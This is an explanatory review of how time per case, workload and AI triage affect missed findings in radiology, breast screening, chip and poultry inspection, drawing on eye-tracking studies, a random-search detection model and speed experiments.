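# Reading speed, workload and missed findings in radiology and visual inspection

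## How findings are missed and what a time budget controls

Visual inspection is the work of examining images or objects for faults that most of them do not have. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, do this work. So do screening readers who check mammograms or cervical smears from people without symptoms, airport officers who check X-rays of luggage, and factory inspectors who check castings or circuit boards. All these reviewers sometimes miss findings, which means they fail to report an abnormality or defect that was present and visible (a false negative). Researchers have long asked whether reviewers miss more when they work faster, take on more cases or work longer. Employers now have a new reason to ask, because artificial intelligence (AI) software can sort cases before a person sees them, and managers then expect each person to handle more.

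Time per case is the time a reviewer spends on one examination, slide, bag or item. A time budget is the time per case that an employer or a rule allows, whether stated in minutes or implied by a quota.

### Search, recognition and decision

A circuit board inspector moves her eyes across the board, notices a mark, and judges whether it is a harmless scratch or a reason to reject the board. A radiologist reads a chest scan in much the same way, but writes a report on anything that might matter. A screening reader only decides whether to call the person back for more tests. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) traces the idea of a sequence (search, recognise, decide) to early work on visual perception. Later studies suggest a somewhat different order, in which experts first take in a global impression, then pick out the most conspicuous abnormalities from it, and only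 then search the rest piece by piece.

The standard classification of misses comes from eye tracking. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. As *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* recounts, they found three types of miss. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it but move on almost at once. In a decision error, the reader looks at the nodule for longer but still does not report it. The cutoff between a brief look and a long one is a convention. Taylor gives 0.48 seconds, and *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives 0.6.

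More time could plausibly prevent a search error, provided the reader spends it on the unexamined parts of the image. It could also prevent a recognition error, because the reader looked away too soon. It is less likely to prevent a decision error, because the reader has already looked at the spot for a long time and misjudged it. An earlier scan or a better account of the patient's symptoms may help more than another ten seconds. Taylor cites one study in which a relevant clinical history raised experienced radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays from 38% to 84%.

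According to *A review of eye tracking*, about 30% of misses in the early chest X-ray work were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. On those figures, a longer look could in principle prevent a little over half of them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that the three types are about equally common in bone, breast and lung imaging, which would raise the share to two thirds. Neither fraction is very reliable. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off for gaze time may put misses in the wrong class. Haste may also spoil a decision, which gaze time cannot show. Still, many misses are clearly not the result of a hurried glance. In one study that *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect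 observer performance* reviews, readers who looked at a nodule and missed it had looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

The mix of errors changes with the type of scan. Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of thin slices through the body, and few readers cover all of it. In an experiment that Diagnostic Imaging described, radiologists looking for lung nodules searched 26.7% of the lung tissue on average, in 3 minutes 16 seconds. They found between 47 and 114 of the 157 nodules, and those who covered more of the lung tended to find more, though the correlation was only moderate. *The cognitive and perceptual processes* puts search errors at 60% for "scanners", who sweep across each slice before moving on, and at 30% for "drillers", who hold their eyes on one region and scroll through its depth, so the same cut in reading time may not affect both groups equally. In a virtual fly-through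 of the colon, there are almost no search errors and most misses are failures of recognition, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*.

Some misses seem impossible to prevent with any time budget. Taylor describes an experiment in which 24 chest radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than 80% failed to notice it, and most of those had looked straight at it. Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State University, takes results like this to mean that haste is usually not the cause. In *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), he notes that in 1949 experienced radiologists missed important findings on about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays, and argues that error rates have hardly changed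 since. But Bettina Siewert of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center says in the same article that short-staffed radiologists have to go faster, and then "it's easy to miss things."

Bruno's history does not settle this, because radiologists in 1949 did not read CT scans with 3,000 images, and heavier workloads may since have offset the accuracy gained from sharper images. Only studies that measure the effect of speed itself can settle it.

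Speed may also matter because it affects when a reader stops searching. Radiologists who find one abnormality often end the search early, a habit called satisfaction of search. Taylor cites a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities each, in which readers detected about 78% of the first findings but only about 40% of the second and third. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reproduces a tally of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre. Of these, 22% were attributed to satisfaction of search and another 7% to abnormalities outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last image of a series. A reader with a long queue has a reason to stop early, but neither set of figures separates hurried readers from unhurried ones.

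### Accuracy in 1,000 cases

Take a breast screening reader with 1,000 mammograms. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader calls the woman back | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Reader clears her | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a reader screens 1,000 women, 10 of whom have the disease, and calls back 8 of those 10 along with 42 healthy women. Prevalence is the share of cases in a reviewer's list that contain the target, which here is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with disease or a defect that the reviewer detects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A false alarm is a flag on a case with nothing wrong, and this reader raises one for 42 of the 990 healthy women, or 4.2%. The recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the reader calls back, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

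Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, since a reader who cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time and miss every cancer. Sensitivity on its own can also mislead. If the reader became more cautious and called back 80 women instead of 50, she might catch a ninth cancer but raise 29 more false alarms, without being any better at telling cancer from normal tissue. A study of reading speed therefore needs to report both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

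An error rate also depends on what it is a share of. This reader misses 20% of cancers, which is 0.2% of all cases. The 30% from 1949 is a share of only the X-rays that showed disease, whereas Brady's estimate of 3–5% for day-to-day error in radiology is a share of all reports.

Prevalence differs widely between jobs. In *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours*, Lamberts, Kasalak and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of urgent head and neck CT scans at a Dutch university hospital were negative, so roughly a third contained something that explained the patient's symptoms. The screening reader in the table sees one cancer in a hundred cases. She also will not learn about her two misses that day. Some misses may surface as interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening, but finding the rest takes a deliberate audit.

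### From a quota to minutes

A quota of cases implies an average time per case, which is the available reading time divided by the number of cases. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports that the average radiologist at about 170 US practice sites read 49.1 examinations a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. Eight hours of uninterrupted reading would allow about 9.7 minutes for each. The busiest quarter of radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9, which would reduce the time for each from 8.5 minutes to 6.5 over the same eight hours.

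Real allowances are shorter, because nobody reads for eight hours without interruption. British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time on reporting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Meetings, advice to other doctors and teaching take much of the rest. At that share, the allowance for the busiest American quarter falls from 6.5 minutes to 3.1. American radiologists may read for more of the day than British ones, so their actual allowance is probably between those two figures. A manager who divides the whole shift by the quota will overstate the time budget, perhaps by a factor of two.

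A manager can set the time per case, the number of cases per shift, and the hours and breaks. These settings constrain one another. Sixty cases at 6 minutes each take six hours to read, so a manager who wants 90 cases must either cut the time to 4 minutes or find nine hours. Each setting still needs its own decision because each could cause misses in a different way. A short time per case ends the search early. Long hours without a break increase time on task, which is how long, or for how many cases, someone has worked since the last break. Psychologists call a fall in detection as time on task grows a vigilance decrement. The number of cases is usually controlled with a volume cap, an upper limit per hour, shift or day. A daily cap of 60 does not prevent a reader from rushing through all 60 in the morning.

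### More images, and more per radiologist

The time radiologists have for each image has shrunk over the years without anyone announcing a new quota. In *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) counted every CT and magnetic resonance (MRI) examination at one US centre. In 1999, each radiologist reading those scans had 2.9 images to interpret per minute of the working day. By 2010, each had 16.1, or one every 3.7 seconds. The number of examinations had grown by about 75% and the number of images tenfold, so the average examination went from roughly 110 images to 640. Radiologists scroll through a stack instead of studying each slice alone, so the seconds per image overstate the time pressure. But counting only examinations misses most of the growth in images. In *Increasing Volume and Complexity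 of Medical Imaging*, Troupis, Lau and Troupis found that images per radiologist rose by 441% at a Melbourne hospital network between 2009 and 2022, while scans per radiologist fell by 13%.

Some of the steepest growth in workload has been on nights and weekends. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, measured the on-call workload at a large Dutch general hospital for each January from 2006 to 2020, weighting each examination by its time, complexity and resources. The workload rose fourfold, mostly because of CT, and the hospital added no on-call radiology staff. At the Dutch university hospital, Lamberts and colleagues found that the on-call workload from urgent head and neck scans rose less, by 130%, between 2009 and 2023, again with no change in staff per shift. The number of CT scans grew by 80%, and the scans also became more complex.

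The latest figures show the same trend. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that complex imaging in England grew by 9% in the year to spring 2025, while the number of consultant radiologists in the UK grew by 4.3%. In the United States, Medicare outpatients waited 27% longer for their scans to be interpreted in 2024 than in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

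Not everyone agrees that the strain on radiologists is growing. A 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, with the economist David Cutler as first author, claimed that declining use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the reply of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research body, that the article relied on data ending in 2016 and that workload per radiologist has since reached historic highs. The institute is not neutral, but its objection about the dates is good, and a co-author of the older study agrees with it.

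### Three forms of AI triage

AI triage software sorts cases by suspicion. Hospitals hope it will relieve some of this load, but so far it has done little. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 26% of UK departments used image prioritisation software, and only 23% of those said it had reduced their workload. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone must check which flags are false.

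The effect of triage on a reviewer depends on what happens to the cases after the software sorts them. Suppose the software rates 600 of the 1,000 mammograms as unsuspicious and is wrong about one of them.

If the software only reorders the list, urgent patients get their results sooner, but the reader still has to read all 1,000 cases, including the ten cancers. Nine of the cancers are now in the first 400 cases, where prevalence is 2.25%, and one is in the last 600, where it is 0.17%. She reads most of the cancers while she is fresh and reaches the low-prevalence cases when she is most tired.

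The software may instead attach a normal tag, a label meaning that the AI found nothing suspicious in a case. The number of cases again stays the same, but the tag changes what the reader expects to find and how much time she or her employer thinks the case deserves. If tagged cases get only a glance, she will probably miss the one cancer among them. People also tend to overlook what they do not expect, as with Taylor's gorilla.

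Removing the 600 cases leaves the reader with 400, of which nine are cancers, a prevalence of 2.25%. The tenth cancer is among the removed cases, so no amount of reading time will find it. The remaining 400 are also likely to take longer to read on average. Clearly normal cases are quicker than average and leave more time for difficult ones, so once they are removed, the same hourly quota gives readers less time for each difficult case.

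A manager setting the time budget should therefore first estimate how many more findings reviewers miss for each minute taken away. Inspection engineers have a formula that links search time to detection, and radiologists have run experiments on reading speed. The manager should then consider the number of cases and the hours, since even a reasonable time per case can add up to too much work in a day. The adjustment for AI comes after that, because most of the evidence on speed and workload comes from lists that no software had sorted. The manager can use these figures to calculate a time budget and, once it takes effect, check the cleared cases for missed findings.

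## Estimating how misses rise when search time is cut: industrial inspection

Inspection engineers use a model in which the inspector's eyes move at random to estimate how much misses rise when search time is cut. Tests on working inspectors show that the model overestimates the effect of search time. It is still a useful starting point because it turns a cut in seconds into a predicted rise in misses, and because its errors show what else a manager needs to measure.

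### The random-search model

An inspector's eyes pause on one small area of a part, then move to another. Each pause, called a fixation, lasts about 0.3 seconds in *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA model of people searching a workstation display. Suppose a part has 67 such areas and a defect in one of them. If the inspector picks areas at random and forgets where she has already looked, each fixation has a 1 in 67 chance of landing on the defect. She needs 67 fixations on average to find it, so the mean search time, τ (tau), is about 20 seconds.

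Her chance of missing the defect on every one of n fixations is 66/67 multiplied by itself n times. With this many areas, that is almost exactly exp(−t/τ), where t is the time she has spent. Her chance of having found the defect by time t is therefore:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

With τ at 20 seconds, she finds 95% of defects in 60 seconds, 78% in 30 seconds and 53% in 15 seconds. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 30 lowers the detection rate by 17 percentage points, and cutting it from 30 to 15 lowers it by another 25, although the second cut saves only half as many seconds. In this model, halving the time changes the miss rate to its square root (5% becomes 22%, which becomes 47%), and doubling the time squares it.

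The oddest assumption is that the inspector does not remember where she has looked. A memoryless model matches human performance well for faint targets hidden in visual noise, but a trained inspector may follow a fixed path across a part. The NASA work therefore treats random search as one extreme and exhaustive search, in which nobody looks at the same area twice, as the other. An exhaustive searcher would cover all 67 areas in 20 seconds, finding 75% of defects after 15 seconds and all of them after 20. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives detection curves for systematic searches with and without overlap between successive looks. Cutting search time also affects a systematic searcher differently, because if she always starts at the same corner and runs out of time, she misses the same part of every item.

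Both extremes assume that an inspector who looks at a defect will report it. Radiologists often do not, as the eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found, and the model needs two corrections to allow for this. If the inspector overlooks a defect half the times her eyes land on it, but might notice it on a later visit, the mean search time doubles to 40 seconds. If she would misjudge the defect however often she looked at it, no amount of time will help. Let A be the share of defects that she would report if she looked at them for long enough. The formula becomes:

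P(t) = A × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

| Time per item | Random search | Random search, 80% ceiling | One systematic pass of 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 95% | 76% | 100% |
| 30 s | 78% | 62% | 100% |
| 15 s | 53% | 42% | 75% |

### When to stop searching

If more time always finds a few more defects, someone has to decide when the next second is no longer worth paying for. Suppose that a find is worth V, a second of the inspector's time costs c, and a share p of items have a defect. After t seconds, the chance that the next second will produce a find is p × exp(−t/τ)/τ. The value of that second is V times as much, and it shrinks as the search goes on. The inspector should stop when it has fallen to c, which happens at:

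t* = τ × ln(pV/(cτ))

In this invented example, finding a defect is worth $500, an inspector costs 2 cents a second ($72 an hour), 1% of items have a defect, and τ is still 20 seconds. The first second of search is worth 25 cents. By about 51 seconds, the value of another second has dropped to 2 cents, and the inspector should move on, having found 92% of the defects. If only 0.2% of items have a defect, she should stop after 18 seconds and will find 60%. Below 0.08%, even the first second of search costs more than it is worth.

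Rarer defects justify less time per item because inspectors spend nearly all their time on items with nothing wrong. When defects are a fifth as common, an inspector examines five times as many clean items for each find, so an extra second per item adds five times as much inspection time per defect found. Less valuable finds also justify less time per item, because each one makes up for less inspection time. However, the best time is not very sensitive to either figure. Halving p or V shortens it by 14 seconds in this example, whatever its starting value, so a manager who misjudges the value of a find by a factor of two will set the time wrong by 14 seconds.

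The formula also implies that an inspector should miss the same number of defective items whatever the prevalence. If 1% of items are defective, she misses 8% of them, and if 0.2% are defective, she misses 40%. In both cases, she misses 8 defective items in every 10,000 items inspected. Real inspectors may behave similarly without using a formula. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density on Inspection Performance* (1973) found that factory inspectors detected a smaller share of faults when faults were rarer, and concluded that they were trying to keep the outgoing percentage of defective items constant. They may have done this by becoming less willing to reject an item, not by searching for less time.

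A factory may accept that result, but a screening service probably would not, because a patient's chance of having her cancer found would depend on how many other patients had cancer. The formula also leaves out the cost of false alarms, so if longer searches produce more of them, the best time is shorter than t*. It also assumes that every item gets the full search time, although an inspector can stop once she finds a defect, but this makes little difference when defects are rare.

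*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) applies the same reasoning to several types of fault at once, whether or not inspectors control their own speed. It started from the view that standard work measurement is a poor way to set an inspection speed, because timing an inspector shows how long she takes but not how many more defects she would have found with more time. In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Colin Drury, an engineer at the University at Buffalo, had proposed an economic method for choosing the speed. He described seven studies in which speed affected accuracy in much the same way whatever the product, though the search models only partly accounted for the results.

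### IBM chip inspectors at five speeds

One of the clearest factory experiments shows that a model's predictions can differ widely from inspectors' actual performance. Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, tested nine women who inspected integrated circuits at IBM and had at least six months' experience. They looked at chips through a microscope, normally for a few seconds each, and 18% of the chips had a visible flaw. A pacing device held each inspector to her normal speed, twice that speed, or one of three slower speeds. She judged 792 chips at each speed.

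The last two columns of the table below are calculations from the random-search model. The first assumes no limit on the share of flawed chips that inspectors could recognise and takes the miss rate at normal speed as given. The second assumes that they could recognise at most 83% and that the mean search time was 28% of the normal time per chip.

| Time per chip | Good chips rejected | Flawed chips missed | Predicted misses, no ceiling | Predicted misses, 83% ceiling |
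|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 1.8% | 29.6% | 48% | 31% |
| Normal | 2.2% | 23.2% | 23% | 19% |
| 1.5 times normal | 2.1% | 16.5% | 11% | 17% |
| 2 times normal | 3.1% | 18.0% | 5% | 17% |
| 3 times normal | 2.6% | 16.4% | 1% | 17% |

Inspectors missed more flawed chips when they worked faster, but they did not reject more good ones. The rate of false rejects did not differ significantly between speeds, and if anything it was higher when inspectors had more time. A manager who judged faster inspectors only by complaints about wasted good chips would therefore not notice the extra misses. In 1,000 chips, 180 of them flawed, an inspector at her normal speed would miss about 42 flawed chips and reject 18 good ones. At double speed she would miss 53 and reject 15, and at the slower speeds she would miss about 31 and reject 21.

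Without a ceiling, the model predicts far too many misses at high speed and far too few at low speed. It predicts that inspectors would miss almost half of the flawed chips at double speed, but they missed 30%. It predicts almost no misses at triple the normal time, but they still missed a sixth. Detection stopped improving at one and a half times the normal time. Adding a ceiling brings every prediction to within four percentage points, though a formula with two adjustable numbers should come close to five data points. Boredom may also have contributed to the plateau, since the inspectors said the slow speeds were tedious.

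Other results from the same experiment also suggest that many misses did not depend on where the inspector happened to look. Each inspector saw the same chips at the same speed on two different days, and on average gave the same verdict both times on 97% of them. If every error had been random, her verdicts would have differed on roughly 10% of the chips, not 3%. Different inspectors also tended to agree, and all nine gave the same verdict on 79% of chips. Schoonard and colleagues concluded that a second inspector would catch fewer of the first one's misses than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two inspectors who each missed 23% of flawed chips would together miss only about 5% if their misses were independent, but they would miss more in practice because they would tend to miss the same chips.

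### One search time for many kinds of defect

Miss rates also varied widely by type of flaw. At normal speed, the IBM inspectors missed only 6% of chips with too little clearance at the edge, and doubling the speed did not increase that. They missed 56% of chips in which two features touched or one feature was too narrow. This rose to 86% at double speed and fell only to 45% at the slower speeds. The faster quota therefore mostly increased misses of flaws that were already hard to see.

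A single value of τ can mislead a manager about the effect of cutting search time. Suppose half of all defects take 5 seconds to find on average and half take 35. The overall mean is still 20 seconds, but the detection rates are 91% at 60 seconds, 79% at 30 and 65% at 15, where the simple model gives 95%, 78% and 53%. At 15 seconds the inspector finds 95% of the easy defects but only 35% of the hard ones, so the overall rate is the wrong figure to use if the hard defects are also the dangerous ones.

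Estimating τ from how long reviewers take to find defects gives a value that is too low, and therefore a time budget that is too short. The defects that take longest to find are missing from the data because reviewers ran out of time or gave up. A better method is to plant items with known defects, test at least three time limits per item, and calculate the detection rate separately for each type of defect. Two time limits would not be enough to distinguish a slow search from a detection rate that stays low however long reviewers look.

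A time budget tested only on experts could also be much too short for new staff, because experienced inspectors may start from a global impression, as expert radiologists seem to. If an expert sees half of all defects at a glance and searches at random for the rest, cutting the time from 60 seconds to 15 reduces detection from 98% to 76%. For a novice who has to search at random for every defect, the same cut reduces detection from 95% to 53%.

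### Who controls the pace

A manager can limit the time for every item, as a conveyor belt does (machine pacing), or set an average time and let the inspector divide it among the items (self-pacing). *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) compared the two using 12 psychology students, six in each group. The students judged whether crosses made of letters, shown on a computer display, had a flaw, and about half of the crosses did. The machine-paced group was right 85% of the time when each display lasted half a second and 90% when it lasted a second. The self-paced group was right 94% of the time and took 1.1 seconds on average.

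The difference between 90% and 94% was not statistically significant, but with six students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. The percentages also combine misses with false alarms, so they do not show which of the two improved. But earlier experiments that Schlegel and Beneke describe found differences in the same direction. In 1975, McFarling and Heimstra asked people to inspect 255 slides of printed circuits in 52 minutes, or about 12 seconds a slide. Those who set their own pace detected more defects than those paced by the machine, and found the work less uncomfortable.

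In 1982, Eskew and Riche tested whether self-paced inspectors do better only because they slow down. They had two people inspect the same items at once while one of them controlled when the next item appeared, so both had the same time for each item. The one in control still did better, perhaps because that person moved on after seeing enough, while the other had too long for some items and not long enough for others.

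This is a reason to set a time budget for the whole list rather than for each case. With a limit of six hours for 60 cases, a reviewer can spend two minutes on an easy case and fifteen on a hard one, which she couldn't do if a timer moved her on after six minutes. Where the process requires a fixed pace, Schlegel and Beneke recommend a trial for each inspection task to find how long people need to reach the desired accuracy.

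### Fast inspectors who miss little

IBM inspectors missed more defects when they worked at twice their own normal speed. Comparing inspectors with one another can hide this effect, because the faster ones may also be more accurate. Schoonard and colleagues tracked the eyes of IBM inspectors as they looked at slides of chips, and had usable data for five of them. The two most accurate were also the fastest, averaging 2.6 seconds and about 9 fixations per slide, while the two least accurate averaged 4.0 seconds and about 15 fixations. Experience does not explain this difference, because the most accurate inspector had the least.

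Drury's later review, *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*, explains why such findings do not conflict. When one person does one task with fixed resources, working faster reduces accuracy. Better training, lighting or equipment changes the task itself and can improve both speed and accuracy. A skilled inspector has, in effect, a shorter τ or a higher ceiling. A manager who notices that the fastest reviewer makes the fewest errors therefore cannot conclude that the others could work at that speed.

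Some of these improvements are larger than any the IBM inspectors gained from extra time. In the 1973 factory study of feedback and fault density, inspectors received faster feedback after twelve weeks, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. Tripling the time per chip at IBM reduced misses by less than a third. The feedback result compares misses before and after the change, so other changes at the factory may have contributed. Still, a manager who can afford only one of faster feedback and longer inspections should probably try feedback first.

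Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s in *Visual inspection* (2012). Summarizing the research in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), she reported that error rates of 20% to 30% are common and that misses are more frequent than false rejects. She also found that no defect is detected by every inspector. The IBM inspectors' miss rate of 23% of flawed chips at normal speed was typical.

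See then ran her own study, in which inspectors had more time. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight types of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. They missed fewer defects than IBM's inspectors but rejected good parts about sixteen times as often, perhaps because they were especially reluctant to pass a faulty weapon component. In See's early results, inspectors took about a minute per part on average, and their accuracy ranged from roughly 10% to 90% depending on the defect. See did not vary the speed, so her study cannot show what a shorter time would have done, but it does show that inspectors can make many errors even with about a minute per part.

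Machine vision could change both parts of the model. A system that marks suspicious spots shortens the search for them, but it does not help an inspector judge whether they are defects, and it may discourage her from searching elsewhere. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, warns that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor. A manager who adds such a system should therefore measure τ and the ceiling again, separately for defects that the system marks and those it misses.

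### Poultry inspection in less than half a second

American law requires a government inspector to examine the carcass of every chicken slaughtered for interstate sale. Under the system in the Federal Register's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), one inspector stands at each line and up to 140 chickens a minute go past. In February 2026, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service proposed raising the limit to 175, with a smaller increase for turkeys, in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026).

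| Line | Birds per minute for each inspector | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens, older system with four inspectors | 35 | 1.71 |
| Chickens, 2014 limit | 140 | 0.43 |
| Chickens, proposed limit | 175 | 0.34 |
| Turkeys, existing limit | 55 | 1.09 |
| Turkeys, proposed limit | 60 | 1.00 |

At 0.34 seconds per bird, an inspector has time for about one fixation. She can't search a carcass in one fixation and can catch only what stands out at a glance, so the random-search model is of little use.

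FSIS argues that this is enough because the inspector's job has changed. In the older systems, government inspectors sorted the birds themselves. Now plant employees remove unacceptable carcasses and trim the rest first, so the birds the inspector sees are more likely to pass. This fits the stopping rule, in which lower prevalence of defects justifies less search time. But the inspector's main task is now to catch defects the employees missed, which may be harder to see than the ones they removed.

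The evidence for the higher speed does not show how many defective birds inspectors miss. FSIS relies partly on a study of 97 chicken plants in 2018 and 2019, some of which had permission to run faster than 140 birds a minute. Salmonella and violations of food safety rules were not significantly more common at the faster plants. But a plant could get permission only if it already had a good record on both, and several of the faster plants ran at less than 160 birds a minute. Inspectors also cannot see Salmonella, so a test for it is weak evidence of whether they overlooked a diseased carcass.

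FSIS inspectors also take ten birds at a time off the line to check them more closely. These checks can reveal widespread problems at a plant, but they are too small to measure rare misses. A line running at 140 birds a minute processes 67,200 in eight hours. If one bird in a thousand left that line with a visible disease the inspector had missed, a ten-bird check would include such a bird about 1% of the time.

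## Choosing the time per scan: evidence from radiology

Radiologists can see a surprising amount in a third of a second, the time a poultry inspector would get for each bird. How much longer they need depends on the type of scan. On chest X-rays, observers given four seconds found lung cancers about as well as they did with no time limit. In a study of only five radiologists, serious misses on abdominal CT more than doubled when they halved their reading time. Several studies of everyday work seem to contradict the CT result, because radiologists had spent at least as long on the scans they got wrong as on the ones they got right.

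### Chest X-rays at four viewing times

In *Lung lesions* (1988), Oestmann, Greene and colleagues showed four observers 120 chest X-rays: 40 with an obvious lung cancer, 40 with a subtle one and 40 from healthy people. The observers viewed each X-ray for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. The researchers compared detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%.

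| Viewing time | Obvious cancers detected | Subtle cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 70% | 30% |
| No limit | 98% | 74% |

A person who flagged 20% of the X-rays at random would detect 20% of the cancers, so observers who had a quarter of a second did only slightly better than chance on subtle cancers, although they caught most of the obvious ones. Unlimited time greatly improved detection of both, to 98% of obvious cancers and 74% of subtle ones. These percentages are the ceilings in the search model.

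Detection fell considerably when viewing time dropped below four seconds, but this result does not justify allowing only four seconds for a chest X-ray in practice. The observers had one question to answer, and two thirds of the X-rays showed a cancer. A radiologist at work also has to check the bones and heart, compare earlier images and write a report.

Other experiments on flat images also suggest that trained readers lose little accuracy when they hurry. In *The effect of reporting speed on plain film reporting errors* (2003), Edwards and colleagues had radiologists report X-rays of injured limbs at twice their normal rate. They detected as many injuries as before, and their false-alarm rate fell from 7.4% to 1.4%. In the experiment behind *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, some radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second and others had no time limit.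 The two groups differed on one measure of how well they told abnormal mammograms from normal ones, but not on another.

### Abdominal CT at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested the effect of hurrying on a much longer task. In *The tradeoff dilemma*, Keen (2015) reports that an experienced radiologist chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Five radiologists, who normally took an average of 10 minutes 9 seconds per scan, each read 12 scans at their usual speed and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed.

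Taken at face value, the results suggest that each minute removed added about 3.3 major misses per 100 scans. That estimate is too uncertain for a manager to give it much weight. Four of the five radiologists missed more when they hurried, but the fifth missed fewer. If speed made no difference, at least four out of five would still do worse at the higher speed about 19% of the time.

The researchers' own test gave a much smaller probability, 3.2%, because it treated the 120 readings as independent, even though two of the radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. Even if the readings had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 3 to 30 percentage points, or 0.6 to 6 extra misses per 100 scans for each minute saved.

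The test scans may also have been unusually hard, since radiologists reading at normal speed missed something major in 10% of them, two or three times Brady's estimate of day-to-day error. The researchers did not report false alarms, so we can't tell whether the hurried radiologists only became worse at seeing abnormalities or also became more reluctant to call something abnormal.

Five of the 16 misses at double speed were on scans in the simplest category, which had no injected dye, no earlier scans to compare and no complex findings. The category describes the scan as a whole, so a small abnormality on such a scan can still be hard to see. These five misses therefore don't by themselves show that hurried readers miss obvious abnormalities as well as subtle ones, which is how Sokolovskaya and colleagues interpreted them.

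The experiments in *Errors in visual search* (2024) also make their interpretation plausible. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, and the paper concludes that little except more time and attention would prevent such misses. The same person was more likely to miss a harder target every time. A hurried radiologist could therefore miss an easy finding that she would have caught on another day. At IBM, by contrast, the faster pace mostly led to more misses of flaws that were already hard to see.

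Outside radiology, there is little doubt that time pressure makes visual search less accurate. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) reviews experiments with letters, shapes and X-rays of luggage, and finds that people under time pressure consistently search faster but less accurately. In one of the baggage experiments, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, hurried participants searched a smaller part of each image before deciding that it contained no threat.

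### A faster flight through the colon

CT colonography is a CT scan of the colon inflated with gas. The radiologist looks for polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, by scrolling through slices or steering a virtual camera through the bowel. In *Increasing navigation speed at endoluminal CT colonography reduces colonic visualisation* (2017), Plumb, Phillips and colleagues showed 23 radiologists videos of 12 colons, with the camera moving at fixed speeds from 1 to 4.5 centimetres a second. Eight of the colons had a polyp 5 to 8 mm across.

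The radiologists found the polyp in 73% of viewings at the slowest speed and 61% at the fastest, a modest loss for a 4.5-fold cut in time. If they had been searching at random, detection would have fallen to about 25%.

Eye tracking helps explain why the readers did better than that. Their eyes followed the polyp in 90% of viewings at the slowest speed but only 53% at the fastest. At high speed they stared at the centre of the screen and evidently noticed some polyps in their peripheral vision. Almost all of them found one polyp at every speed, for example, although fewer than a fifth looked straight at it at the fastest speed.

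Lung nodules seem to be different. In the lung CT experiment that Diagnostic Imaging described, the reader's gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule in 990 of 992 correct detections. A radiologist who skips part of the lung to save time will therefore find almost nothing there. Readers also missed nodules they had looked near. One reported 47 of the 100 nodules that came within their field of close view, while another reported 103 of 124.

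False alarms in the colon experiment also fell as speed increased, from 37% of viewings to 26%. Suppose 100 patients in a list of 1,000 have a polyp. At the experiment's rates, the slowest speed would find 12 more polyps than the fastest and produce about 110 more false alarms. In practice, radiologists would dismiss many of these false alarms, because they normally check a suspicious bump on the flat slices before reporting it. A time budget for slower reading has to include these checks.

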